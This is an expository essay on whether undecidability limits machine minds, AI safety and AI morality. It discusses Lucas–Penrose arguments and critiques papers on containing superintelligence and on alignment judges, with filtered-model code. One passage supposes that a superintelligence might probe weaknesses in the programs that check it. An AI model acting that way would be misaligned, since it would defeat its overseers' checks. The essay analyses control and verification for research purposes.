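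### Other reasons for a human signature

The better arguments for keeping people involved do not depend on undecidability. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, argue that AI will not make software engineering obsolete, because writing code is only part of the job. Engineers also have to find out what their clients want, and clients often cannot explain this until they have used the product. In some public projects, the people affected never agree on what the problem is, because they have competing interests.

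Choosing between a cheaper train and a quieter one is difficult because, unlike an instance of a decision problem, the choice may have no correct answer until somebody decides how much quiet is worth. Pentera calls such a choice "governance, not engineering". Once people have decided how to weigh price against quiet, an algorithm can make the choice.

Another argument is that important knowledge is often not written down. Kang and Shaw give the example of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing two people and injuring 56. The software allowed reverse thrust only when it detected that the plane was on the ground, partly by checking whether the wheels were turning fast enough. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. A perfect checker could have proved that the program met its specification, and the accident would still have happened, because the specification was wrong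 about wet runways. Kang and Shaw also cite a study by the US National Academies that attributes only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code.

Kang and Shaw think this work is unlikely to be completely automated, since so much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. This prediction about technology could turn out to be wrong, because an AI system could interview pilots or study past accidents. The halting problem, by contrast, will remain undecidable for any future system.

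A company or regulator may reasonably want a named person to be accountable for a decision even if a computer could settle every technical question perfectly. In MISRA C, for example, Rule 7.1 bans octal constants (numbers written in base 8). A tool can detect every one of them, but a project that wants to use one still needs a formal deviation. Rule 9.1 is undecidable, yet nobody is allowed to sign a deviation from it because it is mandatory.

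## Can human judgement decide what algorithms cannot?

When a checker returns "don't know", the usual next step is to ask a person. This often helps, because a person may notice something the checker's methods miss. But asking a person overcomes undecidability itself only if people can answer questions that no algorithm can, and mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed since Turing's time about whether they can.

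### Turing's mathematical objection

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replies to several objections to the idea that machines could think. According to one, which Turing called the mathematical objection, the theorems reveal "a disability of machines to which the human intellect is not subject".

His example was whether a given machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. If a machine M answers such questions, we can build a machine D that, like the program contrary, runs M on a description of D and then does the opposite of M's prediction. A person who knows how we built D can see that any answer M gives about D is wrong.

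Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He also pointed out that people often give wrong answers, and that someone who outwits M beats only one machine, not all of them at once. A second machine could easily contain a line that recognises D.

The person's advantage over M is also smaller than it looks. If M never gives an answer, the correct answer is that D never outputs "yes", but we can conclude this only if we know that M will never answer. Being certain that M makes no mistakes would tell us this, because any answer it gave would be wrong. Without that certainty, we can only keep waiting for M's output, as D does.

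In a lecture on 20 February 1947, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He thought it unfair to demand infallibility of a machine when nobody expects it of a mathematician. Allowing machines to make mistakes holds them to the same standard as people, though the halting problem remains undecidable.

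### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a careful conclusion about minds and machines in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1951. He considered an idealised mathematician, who has unlimited time and never makes a mistake. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the argument:

1. Suppose that some machine proves exactly the statements that the idealised mathematician can prove.
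2. The mathematician proves only true statements, so the machine does too.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the machine never proves.
4. The mathematician therefore cannot prove this statement, and cannot disprove it either, because it is true.

So either no machine can match the idealised mathematician, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable (even this mathematician could never solve them), or both. Gödel called this conclusion a "mathematically established fact".

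Gödel believed, but did not claim to have proved, that no machine could match the mind and that no problem was absolutely unsolvable. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) explains that he saw the mind's advantage in its ability to find new axioms. Logicians generally accept his disjunction, that either no machine can match the mind or some problems are absolutely unsolvable. But according to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), there is still no compelling evidence for or against either half.

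Nobody could ever identify an absolutely unsolvable halting question, because a proof that it was unsolvable would itself settle it.

The disjunction concerns an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, so it does not directly apply to engineers. A real person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime, and a program could look up the same answers in a table. So even if the idealised mathematician surpasses every machine, it does not follow that any actual reviewer does.

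### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (not the Lucas who wrote about the history of the halting problem) claimed more than Gödel had. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, published in 1961, he argued that the first half of the disjunction is true. Suppose that somebody offers a machine as a complete model of Ruth, a mathematician. Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

1. A machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", in Lucas's words, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. So there is a fixed set of axioms from which it proves everything that it can prove.
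2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. Ruth can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So Ruth can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of her.

Adding G to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Ruth can repeat the argument. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

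The weak point is step 3. Hilary Putnam had explained why in 1960, in reply to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Ruth can prove "if the machine is consistent, then G is true", but the machine can prove that too. To prove G itself, she has to know the machine is consistent. If the machine is as complicated as a mathematician's brain, she probably has no way to find out.

She cannot simply point out that she is consistent and that the machine is supposed to be her equal, because careful mathematicians have been wrong about their own consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

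Lucas answered that a model of a mind has to be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove everything, including 0 = 1, and people do not believe everything. But people hold contradictory beliefs without concluding that 0 = 1. A program could do the same by abandoning any line of reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem cannot apply to people unless they are infallible and reason only by formal rules. Experiments contradict both assumptions. In some experiments where people estimated magnitudes, a third of the answers were wrong by roughly 30,000%. Charlesworth compares applying the theorem to people to confusing the rules of chess with its players, who can make mistakes even though the rules never put two pieces on one square.

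Paul Benacerraf made a different objection in 1967. To write down the Gödel sentence for her own program, Ruth needs to know which program it is. She might be a machine but be unable to find out which one, or she might be able to read her program but not prove that it is sound. In either case, Lucas's argument can show that she is not one of many other machines, but it cannot rule out the machine she may actually be.

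### Koellner's analysis

Koellner turned this dispute into mathematics by writing down assumptions, deliberately generous to Lucas, about what the idealised mathematician can prove. The mathematician can prove every valid statement of first-order logic, including those too long for anyone to read, and whatever follows from statements already proved. Everything the mathematician can prove is true, and the mathematician can also prove that it is provable. Koellner also assumed the usual axioms of arithmetic and rules for the word "true".

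Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had studied three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine, with these results:

| Claim | Is it consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mathematician can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician can prove that there is such a machine | Yes (Carlson) |
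| There is a particular machine that the mathematician can prove to be such a machine | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. A lottery organiser can know that somebody has the winning ticket without knowing who has it. In the same way, the mathematician could know that some machine is an exact match without being able to identify it. Koellner suggests that overlooking this difference may have misled Lucas.

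These results make Benacerraf's objection precise. They show that these assumptions alone are not enough to refute the idea that the mind is a machine, though they do not show that the idea is true. Lucas could add the assumption that the idealised mathematician can always tell whether a set of axioms is consistent. As Koellner points out, this would assume the conclusion, because no machine can do that.

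Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Peano arithmetic together with the hypothesis is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody knew whether it was consistent. Since November 2026 we have known that it is, thanks partly to a machine. A current example could be the statement that the six-state Turing machine Antihydra never halts. Nobody yet knows whether adding this statement to Peano arithmetic would create a contradiction. It would if Antihydra does halt, because Peano arithmetic could then prove that it halts by following the run.

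### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book, he concluded that mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm, meaning one they could know to be sound. Even if he is right, they may use an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know, as Benacerraf had suggested.

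Penrose answered that this was implausible. He argued that natural selection would not have favoured an algorithm for advanced mathematics, because our ancestors had no use for one, and that if engineers taught a robot mathematics by a known procedure, they would know the algorithm behind it. But evolution could have favoured a general ability to reason that also works in mathematics. Knowing an algorithm is also different from knowing that it is sound. Engineers can inspect every number in a language model but still cannot prove that all its mathematical statements are true, and some are false.

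Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but replied that they can recognise and correct them. Machines can also revise their statements. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) studies machines that can withdraw earlier statements, and counts only the statements they never withdraw. It shows that a form of incompleteness applies to these machines too.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting than the first and thought that most critics had ignored. It tries to avoid the need for an independent proof that the machine is consistent. In outline:

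1. Ruth supposes that she is the machine F, so that F proves exactly what she can prove.
2. She trusts her own reasoning, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "Ruth is F". On her supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But Ruth has just derived that sentence from the supposition that she is F. F′ contains both her reasoning and the supposition, so F′ can prove it after all.

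This is a contradiction, and Penrose concluded that Ruth is not F, whatever machine F may be.

Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from step 2. Suppose only that Ruth is certain that everything she ever accepts by her mathematical reasoning is true, and consider the sentence "Ruth never accepts this sentence". If she accepted it, it would be false, so she can conclude from her certainty that she never accepts it. She has then proved the sentence, so she should accept it. This contradiction doesn't depend on Ruth being a machine, so it is no evidence that she isn't one.

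Later work supports the suspicion that the trouble lies in the notions of truth and proof. Penrose's argument applies "true" to statements that contain the word "true", which easily leads to paradoxes like the liar paradox. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner set up a consistent system that allows such statements. Penrose's argument is invalid in this system, which can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) found that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It also found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature that the paper describes as pathological.

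Penrose has continued to defend the argument. He also proposes that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, but nobody has found such a process in nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses this proposal together with his claims about quantum physics.

### Bringsjord's argument from busy beavers

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues based an argument on the fact that mathematicians had found the busy beaver values for one to four states. The group assumed that if people can find the value for n states, they can eventually find it for n + 1. People could then find every value, which no Turing machine can do. The group did not present the argument as conclusive.

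In 1936, Turing remarked that finding more and more answers to an undecidable problem would take essentially new methods, which suggests a similar idea. Copeland, in *The Mathematical Objection*, interprets this remark as being about human mathematicians.

Bringsjord's argument passed one test in 2024, when people proved the busy beaver value for five states, which several experts had doubted anyone could do. The proof needed new methods, as Turing's remark would suggest. But a machine could produce any finite record of successes. Given enough time, a program that searches all proofs from ZFC would also find the first five values.

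The assumed step from n to n + 1 is also doubtful. Finding the value for six states already requires settling Antihydra, and ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove the value for 215 states. By then, people would have to accept stronger axioms. Gödel believed that human reason could always supply them. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) objects that there is no reason why a machine could not choose axioms too, and that the process is fallible. Frege's axioms, for example, turned out to be inconsistent.

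The progress of 2026 is an even better test because some of it came from AI. BusyBeaverWiki reports that AI has played a larger part in settling the last thousand or so six-state Turing machines than it did in settling the five-state ones. Language models wrote many of the new proofs themselves. Since language models are programs, solving one hard case after another can't be good evidence of an ability to do more than any program can.

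People chose the problems and ran the models, and no AI system has yet found a new busy beaver value. But Bringsjord's argument depends on the ability to get past each new obstacle, and in these cases the proof that got past the obstacle came from the model.

### Marks and the taste of a lemon

Bringsjord later praised Marks's *Non-Computable You* for its "compelling arguments" that people are non-computable. The book's opening argument is quite different from Bringsjord's own. Marks argues that computers cannot experience the taste of a lemon because it is not algorithmic. No description of it, he says, would let a man born without taste or smell experience it. He dismisses the reply that future programs will have such experiences, calling it an appeal to the "Software of the Gaps".

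A function is uncomputable when no algorithm gives the correct output for every input. Marks may be right that no program can taste a lemon, but the taste is not an output. A person who cannot taste anything can still check a program for endless loops as well as anyone else. So even if machines never have experiences, we cannot infer from that which questions they can answer.

Marks's claim about creativity is easier to test. He argues that all computer code results from human creativity and can never be a source of creativity itself. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered her objection in 1950 by saying that machines often surprised him. A programmer who writes a program to search for proofs does not know what it will find. If it finds an important new proof, it is hard to see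 what calling the program "creative" would add.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, is impossible. Their argument does not use the halting problem. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out in steps, which we can shorten to these:

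1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of such a system well enough.
4. So human-level artificial intelligence is impossible.

They define a complex system as one like the weather or a living organism, whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings and does not settle into a regular pattern. They contrast it with a "logic system", which follows strict rules. A Turing machine is a logic system, because its table fixes every step, yet no algorithm can always determine whether such a machine will halt. So the difficulty they describe and undecidability are separate problems, and neither implies the other.

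Rapaport objects that they show only that the models we know today are inadequate. To show that human-level AI is impossible, they would have to prove that nobody could ever find another kind of model. He also thinks that a perfect model is unnecessary. For example, a self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers does not need a mathematical proof that it will never crash. The purpose of AI is to reproduce what the brain achieves, not how it works. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods.

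Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never demanded perfection. They think we cannot model, at any level of accuracy, how even a parrot solves an unfamiliar problem on its first attempt. This answers one of Rapaport's objections, but it doesn't justify the first step of their argument. Engineers trained AI systems to prove theorems and measured the results, without modelling a mathematician's brain.

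Landgrebe and Smith also regard language models as narrow AI, which can answer only questions about what was in its training material. This view has become hard to defend for mathematics, since no training material contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They could still be right that machines will never do other things they mention, such as looking after young children in a playground.

### What AI's new mathematics shows

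The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he began in a simpler mathematical setting and steered the search towards another where he could hope to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, also reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

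These results show that machines can find new mathematics. By his own account, Alpöge was not solely responsible for the Riemann proof.

Proofs found by AI do not affect the undecidability theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is a single statement, and no theorem implied that a machine could not prove it. A program that lists all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually have reached a proof, though not in any realistic amount of time. AI made the search fast enough to finish. However many problems an AI system solves, there will still be halting questions that it answers wrongly or not at all.

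The results do not settle Gödel's disjunction either. A machine that matches people on a thousand problems might fall short on the next one, and both might fail on some problem that is absolutely unsolvable.

Proofs too long for a person to read make it harder to treat human judgement as the final authority on what is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of one proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years. Mathematicians accept the result because programs have checked it.

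An engineer can still have good reason to pass unsettled cases to a person, who may know methods that the checker doesn't use. A second program may also have such methods, so the engineer can compare the person and the program by how many cases each settles and how often each is wrong. Whoever or whatever gets the cases must also be allowed to answer "don't know".

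## Arguments that undecidability rules out safe or moral AI

Several researchers have used undecidability to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system, or that no machine can always act morally. Most of their theorems are correct. They show that no test can give a correct answer for every finished program about whether it is safe. But they do not prevent developers from choosing a program that is easy to check, rejecting any program they cannot check, or limiting what the program can do.

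### The villainess and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, examine the promise that engineers could program ethics into autonomous weapons. They use four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley. In the first, the trolley will hit either children or workmen, so neither choice is good. In the second, you could shoot a villainess who seems about to send the trolley towards some workmen, but she is about to change her mind. In the third, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. A person would do no better than a robot in these three cases, because either there is no good choice or nobody at the scene knows the crucial fact.

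In the fourth version, the villainess says she has reformed and now works as an engineer. She delivers software to control the switch, along with its complete source code. A robot must let her install the software if it never sends a trolley onto a closed track where people are working, and must keep her in custody if any input would make it do so. The robot has all the information, nothing is random, and exactly one choice is right. She promises that the software always finishes quickly, within c × n + c steps on an input of n symbols, which rules out endless loops.

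Even so, no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might deliver. Given any program P and input x, we can write this control software:

```
def control(signal):
    n = len(signal)
    if halts_within(P, x, n):     # run P on x for n steps
        return "closed track"
    else:
        return "open track"
```

If program P halts on input x after 500 steps, any signal of 500 symbols or more sends the trolley towards the workers, but if P never halts, no signal does. A robot that always judged such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

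Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons "cannot always act morally", even when a right choice exists. This follows only if acting morally means being right about every possible program. If the robot tried one signal after another, it would eventually expose every malicious program, but it would hold some honest engineers forever. We would not normally call a guard immoral for failing to understand a million lines of code. We would expect the guard to do something sensible while the question is open, such as refusing the software and letting the engineer go home, but the thought experiment leaves out that option.

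Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better, and they accept that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial. As a practical way round the problem, they recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof. The robot then only has to check the proof, which is decidable. An honest engineer can write simple software that she can prove safe, and the railway can reject any software that comes without a proof.

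Caution can be deadly in the military version of the scenario, where drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot software and use lethal force if it is malicious. If a drone holds back whenever it is unsure, it will let some attackers through, but if it fires when unsure, it will kill innocent people. The designer has to weigh these two kinds of mistake against each other, as would a human soldier inspecting the same software.

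Englert and colleagues also fear that a government could excuse a war crime by a machine as a "provably unavoidable exception". The theorem would be a poor excuse, because it shows that every such machine must fail on some programs, not that any particular failure was unavoidable. They would prefer that nobody develop these weapons. One of their main reasons is that nobody may be accountable for what the weapons do, a concern unrelated to the halting problem.

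### Whether a program will harm people

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same kind of reduction to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. Their "harming problem" is to determine whether running a program R on data D about the world will harm humans. The proof uses this program:

```
def halt_harm(T, I):
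    run(T, I)              # in isolation, so this harms nobody
    harm_humans()
```

A program that runs T on input I and then harms people does harm exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm for the harming problem would also decide halting. The earlier proof about division by zero worked the same way.

For some individual programs, no algorithm can determine which inputs lead to harm. `halt_harm` is an example, because it is a single program and only its input varies. The reply that such theorems are about all programs, and not about one designed to be safe, therefore needs some care. But nobody has to build `halt_harm`, which hurts people whenever a calculation ends.

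Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any computation and that its programming language includes a harmful action. They infer that nobody can compute whether to let it act. But a machine that can run any computation can still be easy to check. Suppose it can affect the world only by setting a room's heating to between 15 and 25 degrees. If no temperature in that range hurts anyone, we know the machine is harmless without analysing its calculations. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore also wrong to say that any solution must simulate the program.

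Their definition of containment is also very demanding. The control system has to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act in every other case. Without the second requirement, a control system that never lets the machine act would qualify. A more useful system would allow only actions it can prove harmless, so it would also block some harmless ones. The theorem shows that no control system can stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one for all programs. It does not show that a superintelligence would escape, although the paper's title suggests it would.

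Alfonseca and colleagues think formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required, cannot help. They argue that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while we would want a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change, with the whole world as its input. This is a fair objection to the heating example, since a thermostat has a narrow task. But we can restrict what a machine does without restricting how it reasons. An AI could search freely for new drugs while a laboratory makes only the compounds that pass a separate safety check. The check might miss a poisonous side effect, but the cause would be gaps in our knowledge of biology, not the halting problem.

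They also write that the best we can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is right for a test that must always answer "harmful" or "harmless", but a sound analyser errs only on harmless programs, as long as its assumptions about the world are true.

A time limit also helps. If the operator always switches the machine off after an hour, we can find out whether `halt_harm` reaches its harmful last line by running T on I in isolation for an hour. Working out the effects of an action is much harder because they may continue long after the machine is off, and this would be true even if halting were decidable.

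Alfonseca and colleagues point out that we are confident our smartphones will not start a nuclear war, even though we have no proof. They doubt that we could be equally confident about a superintelligence. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because a superintelligence, unlike ordinary software, might look for weaknesses in the programs that check it. That would be a concern even if those programs had no theoretical limits.

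### Building AI from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from a similar theorem and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that takes a model's input and output and accepts or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every model whether it is aligned. They also sketch a direct proof using a model that, like the program contrary, does the opposite of what any proposed test predicts.

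They emphasise that the theorem is about an arbitrary model, which engineers do not have to build. Engineers can start with a few components that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that keep the result aligned. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), adds that this supports a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build powerful AI only from components with proven safety properties.

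One of their constructions is very simple:

```
def filtered_model(question):
    answer = model(question)
    if judge(question, answer):
        return answer
    return fallback(question)      # an answer the judge accepts
```

If the model, the judge and the fallback always finish, the judge accepts every output of the filtered model. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so the model could be a huge neural network that nobody understands. Undecidability therefore does not rule out guaranteed alignment in this sense.

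Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write a program that reliably recognises all harmful advice.

Another difficulty is that an AI agent runs its model in a loop. The loop may never end, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time may miss their combined effect. For example, it might accept any dose of a drug up to 10 mg while the agent orders 10 mg every minute. A better judge would also check all the previous doses. To make sure that the loop ends, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the agent or eventually switches the model into one of a few final states. They have in mind a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take about two weeks at a billion billion steps per second, and about 32 final states, so that experts could study each one.

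Guaranteeing that a system eventually halts does not in general make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues state that it does. The villainess's software always halts, but it is still undecidable whether some input makes it send a trolley to the closed track. Such properties become decidable if a single limit on input length or on the number of steps applies to all inputs, because only finitely many cases remain. The proposed counter provides such a limit.

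Even a finite number of cases can be far too many to check. Halting also does not make a system aligned, as Melo and colleagues point out. For example, a program can halt within a second every time and still give harmful advice.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to this proposal in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can, in principle, check any one finite system, but argues that this is not enough for an AI that can rewrite itself, because nobody knows which finite system it will become.

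The first argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof resembles the earlier translation of a machine's run into a formula. For any Turing machine, we can write a formula that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the machine halts, since a run that halts has a finite record. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.

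An engineer rarely needs such a general certificate. A program that rewrites itself inside a fixed terabyte of memory is still one finite system, because its code is stored in that memory. The theorem matters if the program can keep acquiring more memory. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every safety requirement. A particular requirement may still have a short proof that covers computers of every size.

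The second argument is that, for some kinds of change, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe program will still be safe after the change. Suppose "safe" means returning 0 on input 0, and the change makes a program do on input 0 what it used to do on input 1. A safe program then stays safe only if it returned 0 on input 1 before the change, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

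Gumbau Mezquita goes much further and concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, but this does not follow. Suppose a filtered model can rewrite every part of itself except the judge, the fallback and the few lines that use them. If a time limit makes every version finish, the model can keep learning and giving new answers, and the judge will accept them all. The theorem does not cover this system because it applies only to kinds of change that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

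The conclusion can fail even when that assumption is true. In one of the paper's examples, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the change makes it answer only on input 0. The change makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know that a program is safe, we can always predict correctly that it will not stay safe.

Gumbau Mezquita responds to the filtered model by arguing that a system with restrictions on how it may change is no longer truly general. But this makes the conclusion largely a matter of definition. An AI could do every job people can do without being free to delete its own filter.

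The paper also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable enough to do so would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This would be true if the supervisor had to work out by itself whether the first AI was safe. But if the first AI has to supply a proof that it is safe, a much simpler program can check the proof. Proof checkers have verified a proof of the Kepler conjecture, for example, although they could not have found it themselves.

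### Can a machine finish its moral reasoning?

The halting problem also appears in an argument that machines cannot be moral agents, meaning beings that make moral decisions and can be responsible for them:

1. A machine that has learned moral principles from examples answers a moral question by running a computation.
2. Moral reasoning can turn back on itself, as when someone asks whether their own reasons are good ones, so the computation might go on forever.
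3. No algorithm can always determine in advance whether a computation will end.
4. So such a machine cannot reason about morality as people do, and is not a moral agent.

The third step is correct, because an arbitrary reasoning program could run P on x before answering, and it would then reach an answer if and only if P halts on x. But a designer can choose a reasoning program that always ends. Suppose a military drone has ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Its designer can program it to hold fire if it has not reached a conclusion by then. Holding fire may be the wrong choice, but the drone will always decide in time.

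Like machines, people cannot always predict whether their own reasoning will reach a conclusion. Someone facing a painful choice about a parent's medical care cannot know in advance whether more thought will settle it, and often has to decide because time has run out. If this inability disqualified a machine from being a moral agent, it would seem to disqualify people too.

A defender of the argument might reply that people have quick moral intuitions, which let them act when careful reasoning doesn't reach an answer. But a machine can also have a fast rule that takes over when slower reasoning runs out of time. One can still doubt that following such a rule shows moral understanding, or think that a moral agent must be able to feel guilt. These are serious objections to machine morality, but they don't depend on the undecidability of halting.

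### The reports of July 2026

In July 2026, *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?") (Antipov, 2026) reported a proof that AI can never reliably solve certain problems, however much data it has. The story is based on *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), which appeared in Nature Communications in 2026 and is about using measurements to learn how a physical system behaves.

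The system follows an unknown rule F, which turns its state x at one moment into its state F(x) at the next. An algorithm sees examples of states and what follows them. It has to find the numbers λ for which some measurable quantity g is multiplied by almost exactly λ at every step:

g(F(x)) ≈ λ × g(x)

If λ is 0.9, for example, the quantity shrinks by a tenth each time. Complex values of λ describe cycles, such as the seasons. Together, the values of λ summarise the system's trends and cycles.

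Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for certain broad classes of systems, no method works on every member. One such class is the continuous, reversible systems on a disc that preserve area. Every method fails on some system in this class, because the method's estimates don't settle on the right answer as the data grow. A method that makes random choices cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of success on every system.

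The theorem also applies to idealised computers that calculate with exact real numbers, so it is not a form of the halting problem. One obstacle is that an algorithm may be unable to tell when it has seen enough data. Colbrook and colleagues exploit this by altering a system in ways consistent with the data seen so far.

They also proved that learning is possible if the system preserves area (or volume) and we know in advance how far apart F can send two nearby states. A single algorithm then finds the right numbers for every such system and gives error bounds. They used the new methods to forecast Arctic sea ice. For forecasts more than a month ahead, their model was more accurate than IceNet, a neural network with 44 million parameters. Their model had at most 260,100 parameters and took less than a second to train on a laptop.

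The theorem puts a 50% limit on the probability of success that a method can guarantee for every system in a class, including systems constructed to defeat it. The same method might do very well on the systems that scientists actually study. The University of Cambridge announced that in the worst cases "the best an algorithm can do" is 50/50, and Antipov mistook this for a measure of accuracy, meaning that the algorithm's answers would be right about half the time.

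Both the university and the paper suggest that the results may help explain why chatbots make things up. Small differences would grow in a long answer as they do in a chaotic system. This is only an analogy so far, and Antipov rightly says that the research does not prove it. The theorem does not directly address whether engineers can build a safe AI system. Its practical use is to show them what they need to know about a physical process, such as how smooth it is, before they rely on a model learned from data.

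### The "study" of October 2026

In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is mathematically proven"). The article credits the finding to a study in the Transactions of the American Mathematical Society but gives no authors or title. The only relevant theorem it mentions is Rice's, which appeared in that journal in 1953. The study is therefore probably Rice's paper, which is about programs in general and does not mention AI.

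A similar story from September, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence"), uses the theorems of Turing and Rice to argue that an all-powerful digital mind is impossible. This is true if "all-powerful" means able to answer every halting question. The article is wrong to add that the theorems refute the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass people. A machine could surpass people at every task without solving the halting problem.

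The October article infers from Rice's theorem that nobody can prove an AI will always behave safely. This does not follow, as the filtered model shows.

The article presents a second barrier, lack of time, and illustrates it with the problem of finding the shortest route through a number of cities. This problem is decidable, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The article says that trying every route through 30 cities would take 8.4 quadrillion years, which works out to a billion routes per second. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route without trying them all. It needs about a trillion steps for 30 cities, or roughly 16 minutes at a billion steps per second. The article's example from AI safety is much smaller. Six safety settings with ten possible values each have a million combinations, which a computer could list in a thousandth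 of a second at the same speed.
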